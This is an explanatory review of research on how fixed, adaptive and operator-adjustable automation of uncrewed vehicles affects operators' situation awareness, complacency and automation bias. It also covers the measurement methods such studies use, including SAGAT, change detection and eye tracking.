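# Situation awareness and complacency under flexible versus fixed automation of uncrewed vehicles

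## What are flexible and fixed automation of uncrewed vehicles?

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground robot or boat with no pilot or driver on board. A person still directs it, usually from a remote console, and software does part of the work, such as holding altitude, planning a route or picking out possible targets in a video feed. Under fixed automation, the designer decides in advance how much of the work the software does, and that share stays the same for the whole mission. Under flexible automation, the share can change during the mission. Some researchers want the operator to make those changes. They argue that people who choose how much to hand over stay more aware of what their vehicles are doing and miss fewer of the software's mistakes. Experimenters have been testing that idea, or similar ones, since at least 2005.

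### One operator, several vehicles

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) reported in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* that a drone then flying over Afghanistan required four or five controllers, each fully busy with low-level control, much of it by joystick. They worked on a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which aimed to have one person control five or more combat drones. Nobody can steer five aircraft by joystick at once, and the operator may also have other duties. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, cite early US Army results in which soldiers' ordinary duties, such as radio traffic and local security, severely limited their ability to supervise even one vehicle.

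Uncrewed vehicles have to do most things for themselves, so the human's job becomes supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring the vehicles and stepping in when something goes wrong. Removing the human altogether is rarely an option. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo point out that in combat people will keep the power to override the software because commanders change their goals, friendly troops may be in the line of fire, and events will occur that the software cannot handle. That leaves open how much the software should do and who should decide.

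### How much the machine does

The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does and how much say the operator keeps. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale runs from manual work to a machine that acts without asking anyone. At step 7, the machine acts on its own but must report what it did. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, observes that such a scale describes how much permission the machine has but not what its task is. In his account, the level also rises when the machine takes on a broader task ("photograph that bridge" rather than "fly to this point") or controls more resources.

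For permission alone, Miller distinguishes seven grades:

- **Full**: the machine acts and owes the supervisor no report.
- **Inform**: it acts and reports, but the supervisor cannot stop it.
- **Override**: it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval**: it proposes a plan and waits for consent.
- **Recommend**: it suggests, and the supervisor decides both what to do and who does it.
- **Monitor**: the supervisor plans, and the machine only offers criticism.
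- **None**: the supervisor keeps the task.

One mission can mix these. The software might need approval for take-off, have full authority over the flight to the target, and only recommend how to take the photograph. Similarly, in the US missile-defence system THAAD, automation does much of the information gathering, analysis and response selection, while a human controls the execution.

### Who changes the level, and when

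Types of automation are easiest to distinguish by who changes the level of automation and when. In fixed, or static, automation, the designer or experimenter sets the level before the mission and it stays the same throughout. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, calls this the traditional way of building automation and attributes many of automation's known limitations to it. The fixed level can be high or low, so the term covers both a drone that waits for consent before every action and one that never asks for it.

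With adaptable automation, the operator changes the level of automation during the mission. Taylor's example is the aircraft autopilot, which a pilot can adjust at any time. With adaptive automation, the system changes the level by a rule the designer wrote. The rule may respond to an event, as in US Air Force fighters whose software takes over the controls when it detects an imminent crash into the ground. It may also respond to the operator's performance or physiological state, or to a model that predicts when the operator will struggle. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a simulated reconnaissance mission in which one person supervised a drone and a ground robot. The adaptive version switched on a target-recognition aid only if that person had been noticing fewer than half of the unannounced changes on a map.

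Both kinds of change have drawbacks. A system that changes its own level of automation may surprise the operator, and some operators will resent a computer that decides when they may do their own job. Letting the operator choose the level presumably avoids the surprise but adds another decision, possibly at the busiest moment of the mission. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe this as a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs for the US Air Force, likewise warns that operators can become too busy to change the level.

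### Delegation and plays

Adjusting a separate setting for every vehicle would soon become tedious, so much of the work on adaptable automation has turned to delegation, in which the operator gives the automation a task or goal with as much or as little instruction as they choose. The operator acts like a manager with a competent subordinate. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to delegate. The supervisor can set a goal, provide a plan, prohibit certain actions, require certain actions, or state a policy that ranks outcomes and lets the subordinate weigh them.

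A play is a named, prepared group behaviour that the operator can call with one command and then adjust, much as a quarterback calls a play in football. This works because the name's meaning is agreed in advance. Miller describes a prototype planner for combat drones with a play for shutting down an enemy airfield. The operator picks the play and must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The planner already contains the structure of such a mission (fly in, attack, fly out, perhaps suppress air defences first), so these five selections are enough for it to produce a complete plan for several aircraft. An operator with more time or less trust can instead choose the aircraft, fix the waypoints and specify the mission almost down to individual manoeuvres. The planner reports back if the instructions cannot work, for instance if the target is beyond the aircraft's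 fuel range.

Plays are a form of adaptable automation because the operator decides each time how broad a task to hand over. The automation's authority can still be fixed, even when the breadth of the task varies. Miller concedes that his group's early play interfaces kept this authority largely constant. The planner drew up a plan within the operator's limits and submitted it for approval before or during execution.

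### Rerouting three drones

Suppose one operator has three drones on their way to photograph three bridges. The operator then receives a report of a missile launcher close to all three planned routes. Drone 3 has less fuel than the others. The table shows the same few minutes under manual control and then under each type of automation.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | What the machine does | What the operator must then monitor |
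|---|---|---|---|
| Manual routing | Draws new waypoints for one drone after another | Flies the waypoints | All three drones, two of which keep heading for the launcher while the operator works on the first |
| Fixed, approval required | Checks three proposed routes and accepts or rejects each | Plans the routes and waits | The quality of each proposal, and the time left to answer |
| Fixed, override allowed | Nothing, unless a route looks wrong | Plans the routes, flies them and reports | Routes already in progress, with no request that forces a look |
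| Adaptive | Approves routes until the system takes over | Tracks the operator's performance and, if it drops, stops waiting for approval | The routes, and whether the system still waits for consent |
| Adaptable, set drone by drone | Lets drones 1 and 2 reroute themselves and plans drone 3 by hand | Plans two routes and flies all three | Two machine-made routes, one hand-made route, and whether the chosen settings still suit |
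| Adaptable, by play | Calls "avoid and continue" and adds "stay east of the river" | Plans for all three drones within that limit | Whether the play suits this threat, and whether drone 3 has the fuel for the result |

The operator has something to watch under every arrangement in the table. Of the adaptable arrangements, the play takes the fewest commands, but it also sets three routes at once, and the operator may not have looked closely at any of them.

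### Awareness and the ways of losing it

The operator needs what is usually called situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels. At the first level, perception, the operator sees the launcher's symbol appear and reads drone 3's fuel gauge. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that the launcher can reach the planned route and that a detour will use fuel drone 3 can hardly spare. At the third, projection, the operator foresees that drone 3 will have to turn for home before it reaches its bridge. An operator can easily reach the first level without the third, but needs the third to save the photograph.

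Mode awareness, a narrower concept than situation awareness, is knowing which automation setting is in force and what it will do. An operator who forgets that a drone is on manual routing will wait for it to reroute itself. Under adaptive automation, an operator can make the opposite mistake and wait for an approval request after the drones have already turned. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, traces such confusion to mistaking the current mode, misunderstanding what it is doing, and having trouble predicting what comes next. It reports that mode problems played a part in four then-recent airline accidents. Any flexible design carries this risk because operators can forget which setting they chose.

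Reliance is the degree to which an operator lets automation act or accepts its output. Relying on a good route planner is sensible. Complacency is monitoring automation less than the situation warrants, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. For example, suppose the planner has an out-of-date position for the launcher and sends drone 2 within range of it. After seeing a dozen good detours, a complacent operator may not check the route and may miss the error.

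Automation bias is following an automated recommendation without adequately checking other evidence. In the version with approval, the planner proposes the same bad route, and the operator accepts it even though the map beside it shows the launcher's current position. An experiment by Rovira and colleagues, reported by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, produced such errors. Participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit, using an aid that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. When the aid was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply if it had ranked the options or picked one, but not if it had only presented information about them. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, probably because people had seen fewer of its errors. The experiment illustrates the problem but does not test the proposed solution, because the task involved no uncrewed vehicles and participants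 did not choose the aid's level of automation.

### The claim

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman made the standard case for flexible automation in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). They argued that flexibility in "human-adaptable automation" can bring better situation awareness, a more balanced mental workload and better overall performance. They contrasted this with both static and adaptive automation, and proposed delegation through plays to get these benefits while keeping the workload manageable. A more balanced workload is not necessarily a lower one, because operators must put effort into choosing how to use the automation. The hope is that they will do this in quiet periods and save more effort in busy ones.

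Complacency is not on that short list, but it is part of the same argument. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo name over-reliance, fading skills and reduced awareness as pitfalls of static automation that adaptive and adaptable designs can help avoid. Five years earlier, Miller and colleagues had claimed further benefits, including more accurate decisions about when to use automation and better physical and mental health, which they attributed mostly to the operator staying engaged in making and reviewing the plan.

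This is a strong claim. If the operator of the adaptable system sets all three drones to reroute themselves, subject to override, the screen then shows what it would show under fixed automation at the same level. If the claim holds in its purest form, the operator who chose the setting should still know more about the routes, and catch the bad one sooner, than an operator who had no choice. An experiment that compares free choice with a different fixed level changes both the choosing and the level, so it cannot show which made the difference.

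In 2022, the National Academies listed the effect of play-based control on situation awareness as a research gap. They suggested that awareness might fall because an operator who queues many tasks with a few commands may be slower to notice when one of them needs attention.

### What "flexible" covers

Miller and Parasuraman use "flexible" for automation that the operator adjusts, but others use it more broadly. The National Academies use "flexible autonomy" for any automation whose level can change over time, whether a person or the system changes it. *Designing by Degree*, a design framework that its developers tried out on the case of an uncrewed naval vessel, applies the word to adaptive automation. The 2006 book chapter *Adaptive Automation* also associates adaptive automation with flexibility in its subtitle, "Building Flexibility into Human-Machine Systems".

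"Adaptive" is also used inconsistently. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, use it for an interface through which operators assign tasks to the automation when they choose, which is adaptable automation by the definition above.

The loose vocabulary affects how people read the evidence. In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and others published experiments in which people used plays to direct teams of robots in a game of capture the flag. Freedy and colleagues cite that work as documenting the benefit of adaptive over static automation. Parasuraman himself, writing with Barnes and Cosenzo in the same year as Freedy and colleagues, cites it as preliminary evidence for adaptable automation, which better describes what the participants did.

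Even the term "static" can mislead. In the reconnaissance experiment with the target-recognition aid, the static version switched the aid on at a preset point partway through the mission. The level of automation therefore changed, but the timing did not depend on the operator's wishes or performance.

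## Why might choosing the automation keep a supervisor alert?

Miller and Parasuraman's claim needs a mechanism, some reason why the act of choosing should change what a supervisor notices later. The case for delegation suggests one with four steps:

1. To choose a level of automation, the operator has to look at the situation.
2. Giving the instruction leaves the operator with an expectation of what the vehicle will do.
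3. With that expectation in mind, the operator notices more easily when the vehicle does something else.
4. The operator therefore catches failures sooner.

All of this is plausible, but each step holds only under certain conditions.

### Does choosing make people look?

Suppose an operator has three drones heading towards a missile launcher, and lets drones 1 and 2 reroute themselves but plans drone 3's route by hand. The operator has presumably read drone 3's fuel gauge and thought about the length of the detour. Under fixed automation, the same person might have had no reason to do either. But operators look only as closely as they think the choice requires. An operator who habitually sets every drone to reroute itself at the start of each mission learns nothing from choosing. What an operator does learn can also become outdated, because the launcher can move ten minutes after the choice.

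Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, provide some evidence on what people consider when they choose, although their participants chose what the display showed and not the level of automation. Participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an aid that was sometimes wrong. In one condition they could decide how much they saw of the basis for the aid's advice (its transparency). They picked the higher setting on 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the riskiness of the decision made no difference. They were no better at telling the aid's good advice from bad than they were with a fixed amount of information.

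### What the operator expects

The idea that delegation makes deviations easier to notice comes from *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014), a short theoretical paper. Miller argues that delegating a task sets expectations about actions and outcomes, so communication can focus on departures from them. His example is an anaesthetist who supervises several subordinates, reviewing their plans at the start, hearing periodic updates, and interrupting other work only for significant deviations. Similarly, an operator who has told drone 2 to stay east of the river can check whether it is doing so with one glance at the map.

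The precision of the operator's expectation depends on the instruction. Miller points out that the same play can cover an endless variety of behaviour. An operator who has only called "avoid and continue" knows that the drones will turn, but not where, and so has little to compare their tracks with. Adding conditions or reviewing the plan makes the expectation more precise but takes time. The fastest way to delegate therefore gives the least help in spotting deviations, which is a problem because speed is much of the appeal of plays.

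Instructions also leave many gaps, and machines fill some of them with built-in defaults, such as flying back to a set point after losing the control signal. An operator who has forgotten the default may mistake a correct response for a failure, so Miller accepts that delegation will still produce surprises.

A more serious problem for the argument is that some failures involve no deviation from the plan. In the example of the planner with the out-of-date launcher position, drone 2 follows its planned route perfectly. The operator can anticipate the failure only by comparing the route with the launcher's true position. The anaesthetist is better placed because the subordinates can report trouble, whereas a drone working from bad data detects none.

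An operator who notices a failure must still work out what has gone wrong and find a better route. Adaptable automation might also help with this, because someone who sometimes plans routes by hand stays in practice.

### What choosing costs

An operator can also choose a high level of automation once and then stop monitoring it, in which case adaptable automation is in practice the same as fixed automation. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) class the autopilot as static automation because its level stays the same unless the pilot intervenes. Taylor, however, used the autopilot as an example of adaptable automation. Both descriptions are reasonable, and which fits better depends on how often the pilot intervenes. Interpreting an experiment on operator choice therefore requires knowing how often participants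 changed the level of automation.

Repeatedly adjusting the automation takes attention, which Vogl and colleagues see as a problem for pilots who are already overtaxed. While the operator changes one drone's settings, nobody is watching the others.

Frequent changes also make mode confusion more likely. If each of three drones can be in any of four settings, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations, compared with one under fixed automation. A play makes the settings easier to track by changing all three drones together, at least until the operator makes an exception for one.

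### Complacency as a matter of attention

Whether these costs outweigh the benefits depends largely on where the operator's attention goes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental evidence, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator with a radio message to answer and a route to draw will look at those, because nobody else will do them, and will look less at the drone that is flying itself. Both experts and novices were complacent, and simple practice did not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends on similar processes of attention, and found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

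The psychologist Christopher Wickens uses a model that makes the role of attention more exact. As Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, sets it out, the tendency to look at a given part of the display is roughly

P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly a part of the display catches the eye, and effort is how much work it takes to look there. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is the importance of the task that part of the display serves. After an hour of faultless route planning by the automation, the operator hardly expects to find a bad route and so looks less often.

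Operators who give the automation an instruction know what to expect, which helps them recognise a wrong route when they look at it. But people normally delegate a task because they think the automation can do it, and someone who expects no trouble looks less often. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

Parasuraman and Manzey's account implies that choosing the automation should reduce complacency only if it moves attention back towards the automated task. That could happen if the operator hands over two easy routes and uses the time to check a doubtful one. But the operator could just as easily hand over the doubtful route to get on with the radio messages, which would move attention away from it. The account also implies that choosing should make little difference when the operator has only one task, because there is little complacency to reduce. As the workload rises,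 any benefit should shrink or even turn into a disadvantage, because adjusting the settings is a manual task that competes with monitoring.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, more automation helps more in routine work and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. More automation can mean that it does a larger share of one kind of work, or that it extends beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action.

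Performance drops further when a higher degree of automation fails, and Wickens attributes this partly to lost situation awareness. People look less at a process that automation is handling. They also understand it less well because they are no longer acting themselves. He links this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they have produced it.

He illustrates the hypothesis with an experiment on a simulated robotic arm. Participants steered the arm past hazards by hand, steered it by hand with a guidance line on the display, or let an autopilot follow the line. They had several hours of practice and six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. The autopilot had produced the best routine performance, but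 its users did worst when it failed. The guidance line on its own also improved routine performance, and it reduced performance very little when it was wrong.

The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original publications gave effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and measured how well the ranks agreed, using Kendall's tau. A tau of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

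| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance of the automated task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when operators had to take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

Three of the four results reached statistical significance, and the result for workload narrowly missed it. The results support the hypothesis, but the evidence on awareness is mixed. Five of the eleven experiments found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Two of the four that found no effect involved uncrewed aircraft. The researchers also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so the awareness result partly reflects automation bias. Wickens himself calls the effect on awareness weak, and cautions that the correlation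 does not show that lost awareness causes the poor response to failure. Because the method uses ranks, it does not measure the size of any of these effects.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six tested a breakdown, so the second figure is weak evidence for a design rule. It does fit Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation that people make errors with decision aids because they may stop generating and exploring their own alternatives when they receive a recommendation. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces.

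### Does choosing a high level oneself avoid the trade-off?

The meta-analysis compares degrees of automation, so it doesn't show whether people do better with a high level that they picked themselves. The generation effect gives only modest grounds for thinking they do. An operator who sets drone 2 to reroute itself may well remember doing so, but has produced nothing that would help in judging the new route. An operator who adds "stay east of the river" has produced part of the route, and one who plans it by hand has produced all of it. But both of these operators have also taken work back from the machine. By Wickens's reasoning, this is just a lower degree of automation, which reduces the harm from failures but also gives up some of the benefit in routine operation.

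Adaptable automation might still beat any single fixed level if the operator switches levels at better times. The operator could use high automation while the planner's information is good and take back control of the routes when that information looks doubtful. To do this, the operator needs some warning that the automation is about to go wrong. According to Wickens, people respond particularly badly to the first failure because they do not expect it.

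Wickens is more hopeful about transparency. In a study he describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Half of them also had a display that showed the conflict in profile, with the aircraft's altitudes. When the aid first gave advice that would have brought an aircraft too close to another, the people with the extra display coped much better, and they also answered questions about the airspace more accurately. In research on delegation, an interface for calling plays may also draw the planned routes on a map. Operators might then be more aware of their vehicles because they can see the plan, even if choosing it had no effect.

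### Three explanations for the same result

Suppose people who set the level of automation themselves notice more failures than people who work at a fixed high level with identical displays. Choosing the level could itself be the cause, by changing what people look at and expect, as described above. But the two groups would also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

One possible reason is that the level of automation changes at all. Whoever makes the change, it might break up a long spell of passive monitoring or bring help when the operator needs it. In the simulated reconnaissance mission that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, participants did not choose when the target-recognition aid came on. They still noticed more changes on the map, and answered questions about enemy threats better, when it came on in response to their own poor performance than when it came on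 at a preset time. Because the changes were on the map, the experiment tested awareness of the wider situation and not whether people caught the aid's mistakes. *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive automation generally improved operators' understanding of the automation and, in a small body of research, their recognition of its failures. Another review, *Teaming with Technology*, warns that opaque or badly timed switching can narrow operators' attention and erode their trust.

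The other possibility is that supervisors who chose their automation level used less automation. Lehman (2019) found that participants tended to keep control themselves even when the automation was highly reliable, and even though they ran out of time on some tasks as a result. If drone supervisors do the same, they will spend more of the mission at low levels of automation, where the lumberjack hypothesis predicts fewer problems after a failure. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a benefit from a lower level alone. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target but left the decision to fire to the pilot than when the whole process was automatic. Supervisors might instead choose very high levels and could then miss more failures, which would hide a real benefit of choosing.

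What an experiment can show therefore depends on the group with which it compares the choosers:

| Comparison group | How the choosers differ from it | What could explain better results for the choosers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed high level | They choose, their level changes, and their average level is probably lower | Choice, change or less automation |
| Fixed level close to the choosers' average | They choose, and their level changes | Choice or change |
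| The same sequence of levels as a chooser, imposed by the experimenter | They choose, and the changes suit their own needs | Choice, or better-timed changes |

The imposed sequence comes closest to isolating the effect of choice, because both groups spend the same time at each level of automation and see the same number of changes. It is still an imperfect control. A change that one operator made because of a radio call may come while the other is checking a route, and the surprise alone could make the second operator miss something.

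## How are awareness, complacency and reliance measured?

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from what operators answer, notice, look at or do. Even with a well-chosen comparison group, an experiment on operator choice can mislead if its measures respond to something other than awareness or complacency. This is a particular problem for delegation, because choosing the automation can also change an operator's workload, confidence and use of the display, which all affect the usual measures.

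### Asking operators what they know

The best-known measure of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays, asks the participant questions about the mission and compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. For the three drones on their way to photograph bridges, the experimenter might ask where the launcher is (perception), which planned route passes within its range (comprehension) and which drone will have to turn back first (projection).

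SAGAT has more evidence of validity than any other tool, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 systematic reviews. Much of that evidence comes from a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, SAGAT's developer. SAGAT showed a difference in awareness where theory predicted one in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used the technique as intended. Treating those results as evidence of validity assumes that the predicted differences were real. The meta-analysis did not measure how often SAGAT would show a difference where none exists, which is the error to worry about when testing an appealing idea like delegation.

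Endsley found no harm to performance from freezes in the 11 studies that tested for it, but a freeze may still alter what the experimenter wants to measure. A participant asked about drone 3's fuel will probably watch the gauge more closely afterwards. Freezes also break up the long, uneventful stretches in which complacency is supposed to develop.

Another common mistake is adding all the answers into one score. Someone who has called a play may know where the drones will end up but not where they are now, and a single total could hide both facts.

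The main alternative is to question the operator during the mission. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the operator accepts a question when ready and answers it with the displays still in view, while the experimenter records accuracy and response time. Because the operator can look up the answer, a quick response is supposed to show that the operator knew it or knew where to find it, but it may only mean that the operator had nothing else to do. Endsley found that SPAM scores correlated with workload, and that SPAM showed the predicted difference in only 64 per cent of studies. In 6 of 15 studies, the questions harmed performance or added to workload. An operator who calls a play instead of drawing three routes may have more time for questions and seem more aware for that reason alone.

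Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, put yes-or-no questions into the messages that participants received during a simulated reconnaissance mission, such as whether enemy troops were within two grid squares of a given sector. Participants can get half of such questions right by guessing. The questions covered perception and comprehension but not projection, where an operator who has delegated a plan might be expected to do best.

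Self-ratings are much easier to collect. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness after the mission, so the rating doesn't interrupt their work. But they can't account for what they never noticed, so an operator who missed the launcher's move has no reason to give a low rating. Most of the studies that *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers found no significant correlation between SART and question-based measures, though a few found moderate ones. Ratings also tend to rise with confidence and to depend on how well the mission went. Operators who choose their own settings may well feel more in control, so higher SART scores among them would be weak evidence that they know more about their vehicles.

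None of these methods was designed for operators who direct military vehicles from a console. Salmon et al., in *Situation awareness measurement*, reviewed the techniques available for military command and control and concluded that no valid and reliable technique had yet been designed for that setting.

### Noticing changes on the display

A change detection test measures whether operators notice and report unannounced changes on the display, such as an icon moving on the map. The test runs without stopping the mission and gives many data points per person.

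People often miss changes on a display when something else happens on the screen at the same moment. Parasuraman and colleagues cite a 2004 study by the psychologist Paula Durlach that used a military map display. Participants detected 79 per cent of changes in icon position under normal conditions but only 37 per cent when a distracting event, such as a window closing, coincided with the change.

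Under adaptable automation, an operator who opens and closes a settings window for each drone adds screen activity that can coincide with changes on the map. This operator could miss more of those changes than one whose settings are fixed, even if both are equally attentive to the vehicles. An experimenter who wants to avoid mistaking this for inattention has to record what else was happening on the screen at each change.

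An earlier experiment shows in more detail which changes are easy or hard to see. Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, had 18 students watch a map display that the US Army was already using. Apart from the participant's own position, the map never showed more than one icon. The students noticed every appearance and disappearance but missed about a quarter of the changes from one vehicle type to another. They noticed only 53 per cent of changes between the symbols for a wheeled vehicle and a Bradley fighting vehicle, which look alike. They also missed more than a quarter of short moves near the edge of the map, and they detected only about half of the changes that coincided with the end of another task, such as sending a text message.

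The students did not know the system, and some of the changes made no military sense, such as a friendly unit turning into an enemy one. They therefore had to rely on eyesight, attention and memory, without an understanding of the mission. A supervisor who knows why the launcher matters might watch its icon more closely than these results suggest. Change detection is good evidence of perception but rather weak evidence of comprehension and projection, because a supervisor can report that the icon has moved without realising that it now threatens drone 2.

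### Watching the eyes

Eye tracking records where operators look, for how long and in what order. The time between looks at the same part of the display is especially relevant to complacency. Mumaw and Billman call this neglect latency in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. If an operator has not looked at a drone's track for four minutes, we can be fairly sure that the operator does not know about a turn the drone made two minutes ago, unless an alert or a movement at the edge of vision revealed it.

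When an operator did look at a display, we can be much less sure what they understood. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment in which the autopilot of a Boeing 747-400 was in a mode that would keep the aircraft from descending on schedule. Of 20 pilots, four made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode on the display but did nothing about it. They may not have taken in what they saw or known what that mode would do. Eye tracking cannot distinguish between these explanations, nor can it detect when a pilot is looking at the instruments but thinking about something else.

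Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining gaze with other evidence, including questions during the task and a test of whether the pilot understands the system. They suggest that the best evidence may be that the pilot takes the right control action in a situation staged to require one, since the pilot has then probably noticed and understood the problem. For adaptable automation, researchers could similarly check mode awareness by asking operators which setting each drone is in and what it will do next, then comparing the answers with the software's log.

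An overall mission score is a poor substitute for measures of awareness, complacency and reliance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator with a good route planner can still finish a mission with three photographs while knowing very little about it.

### When does a missed failure count as complacency?

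Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, identified three features that definitions of complacency have in common:

- A person is monitoring an automated system.
- The person checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires.
- The poor monitoring has an observable effect on how the system performs, usually because the person misses a failure or reacts to it very late.

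Researchers have often counted missed failures or timed slow responses and inferred poor monitoring from the results, without measuring the monitoring itself. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to that inference in 2000. They argued that a missed failure proves complacency only if the operator sampled the automation less often than an optimal monitor would have. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their further argument that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for not detecting a signal.

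An operator can miss most bad routes while monitoring as well as anyone could. Suppose a bad route is visible for 20 seconds before the drone commits to it, and the operator has so much else to do that the best schedule allows one look at that drone per minute. If bad routes appear at random moments, an operator who follows this schedule perfectly will still see only 20/60, or one in three, of them. The fault then lies with a system that gives people too much to watch.

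Somebody has to work out the optimal schedule, which is very difficult to do rigorously for supervisory monitoring, according to the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The schedule depends on how often failures occur, how long they remain visible, how serious their consequences are and what the operator neglects while looking for them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) models a flight simulation in which software handled one of several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the paper applies it to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor detection, their monitoring would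 be expected to become less efficient. The result therefore undercuts the usual interpretation of those experiments, at least to the extent that one accepts the model's penalties.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, observed more directly whether people checked an aid's diagnoses. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule with an aid that diagnosed faults. The relevant readings stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, then remained visible for ten seconds. For most faults, two to four particular readings were enough to verify the diagnosis, so the researchers could see whether a participant had opened the necessary readings before accepting it.

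In earlier experiments with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked it properly, but a minority had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid. From their own results, Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people who do this discount the contradictory evidence, while others look at it without taking it in. Delegation might encourage an operator to check more, but it is less clear why it would help someone who has seen the evidence and still trusts the machine.

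Hiding the readings until a person clicks on them addresses only part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. Researchers can tell how much checking a person needs to do to be certain, but not whether certainty is worth the time when the aid is nearly always right and the person has other tasks to do. Clicking for every reading also takes more work than checking most drone displays, so people may check less in the laboratory than they would elsewhere.

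### Reliance and compliance

Suppose the drone operator also has an aid that sounds an alert when a route enters the launcher's range. Compliance means acting when the aid sounds an alert, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than the general one of letting automation act.

Compliance and reliance need not go together. If the aid often sounds for safe routes, the operator will probably start to ignore the alerts, and compliance will fall. If it sometimes misses a dangerous route, the operator has reason to keep checking when no alert sounds, and reliance will fall. Someone who answers every alert at once may still not trust the aid when it is silent, so a single score for "trust" or "use of automation" can easily hide the difference.

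Too much reliance leads to errors of omission, where the operator does nothing because no alert came, while too much compliance leads to errors of commission, where the operator takes a wrong action because the aid prompted it.

The level of automation affects which errors an experiment can observe. Operators who must approve the planner's routes can err by accepting a bad one, while those who can only override the planner can err by failing to override a bad one. If participants who can choose their level of automation mostly choose approval, and the fixed group has only override, a difference in the groups' error rates partly reflects these different kinds of error.

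Neither behaviour is wrong in itself. Accepting 95 per cent of the planner's routes is sensible if 95 per cent are good and the operator rejects the others. To find over-reliance, the experimenter has to analyse the cases where the automation was right separately from those where it was wrong.

### Why the first failure matters most

An operator who has seen 50 good routes in a row has had ample opportunity to become complacent, so the first bad route tests the behaviour that the delegation claim is about. Once the operator has caught that error, or learned of it afterwards, they know the planner can fail and are warier during later failures. In the life-support experiments, people were more likely to accept a diagnosis unchecked if they had never experienced the aid failing. Averaging results over ten failures can therefore make complacency look much milder than it was at the start.

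The drawback is that each person can have only one first failure. Suppose 8 of 20 operators who choose their automation miss it, compared with 12 of 20 under fixed automation. If choosing made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. Small experiments on first failures can therefore easily miss a real benefit of delegation. Recording reaction times and the amount of checking before the failure helps, since both contain more information than a hit or miss.

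### More discerning or just more suspicious?

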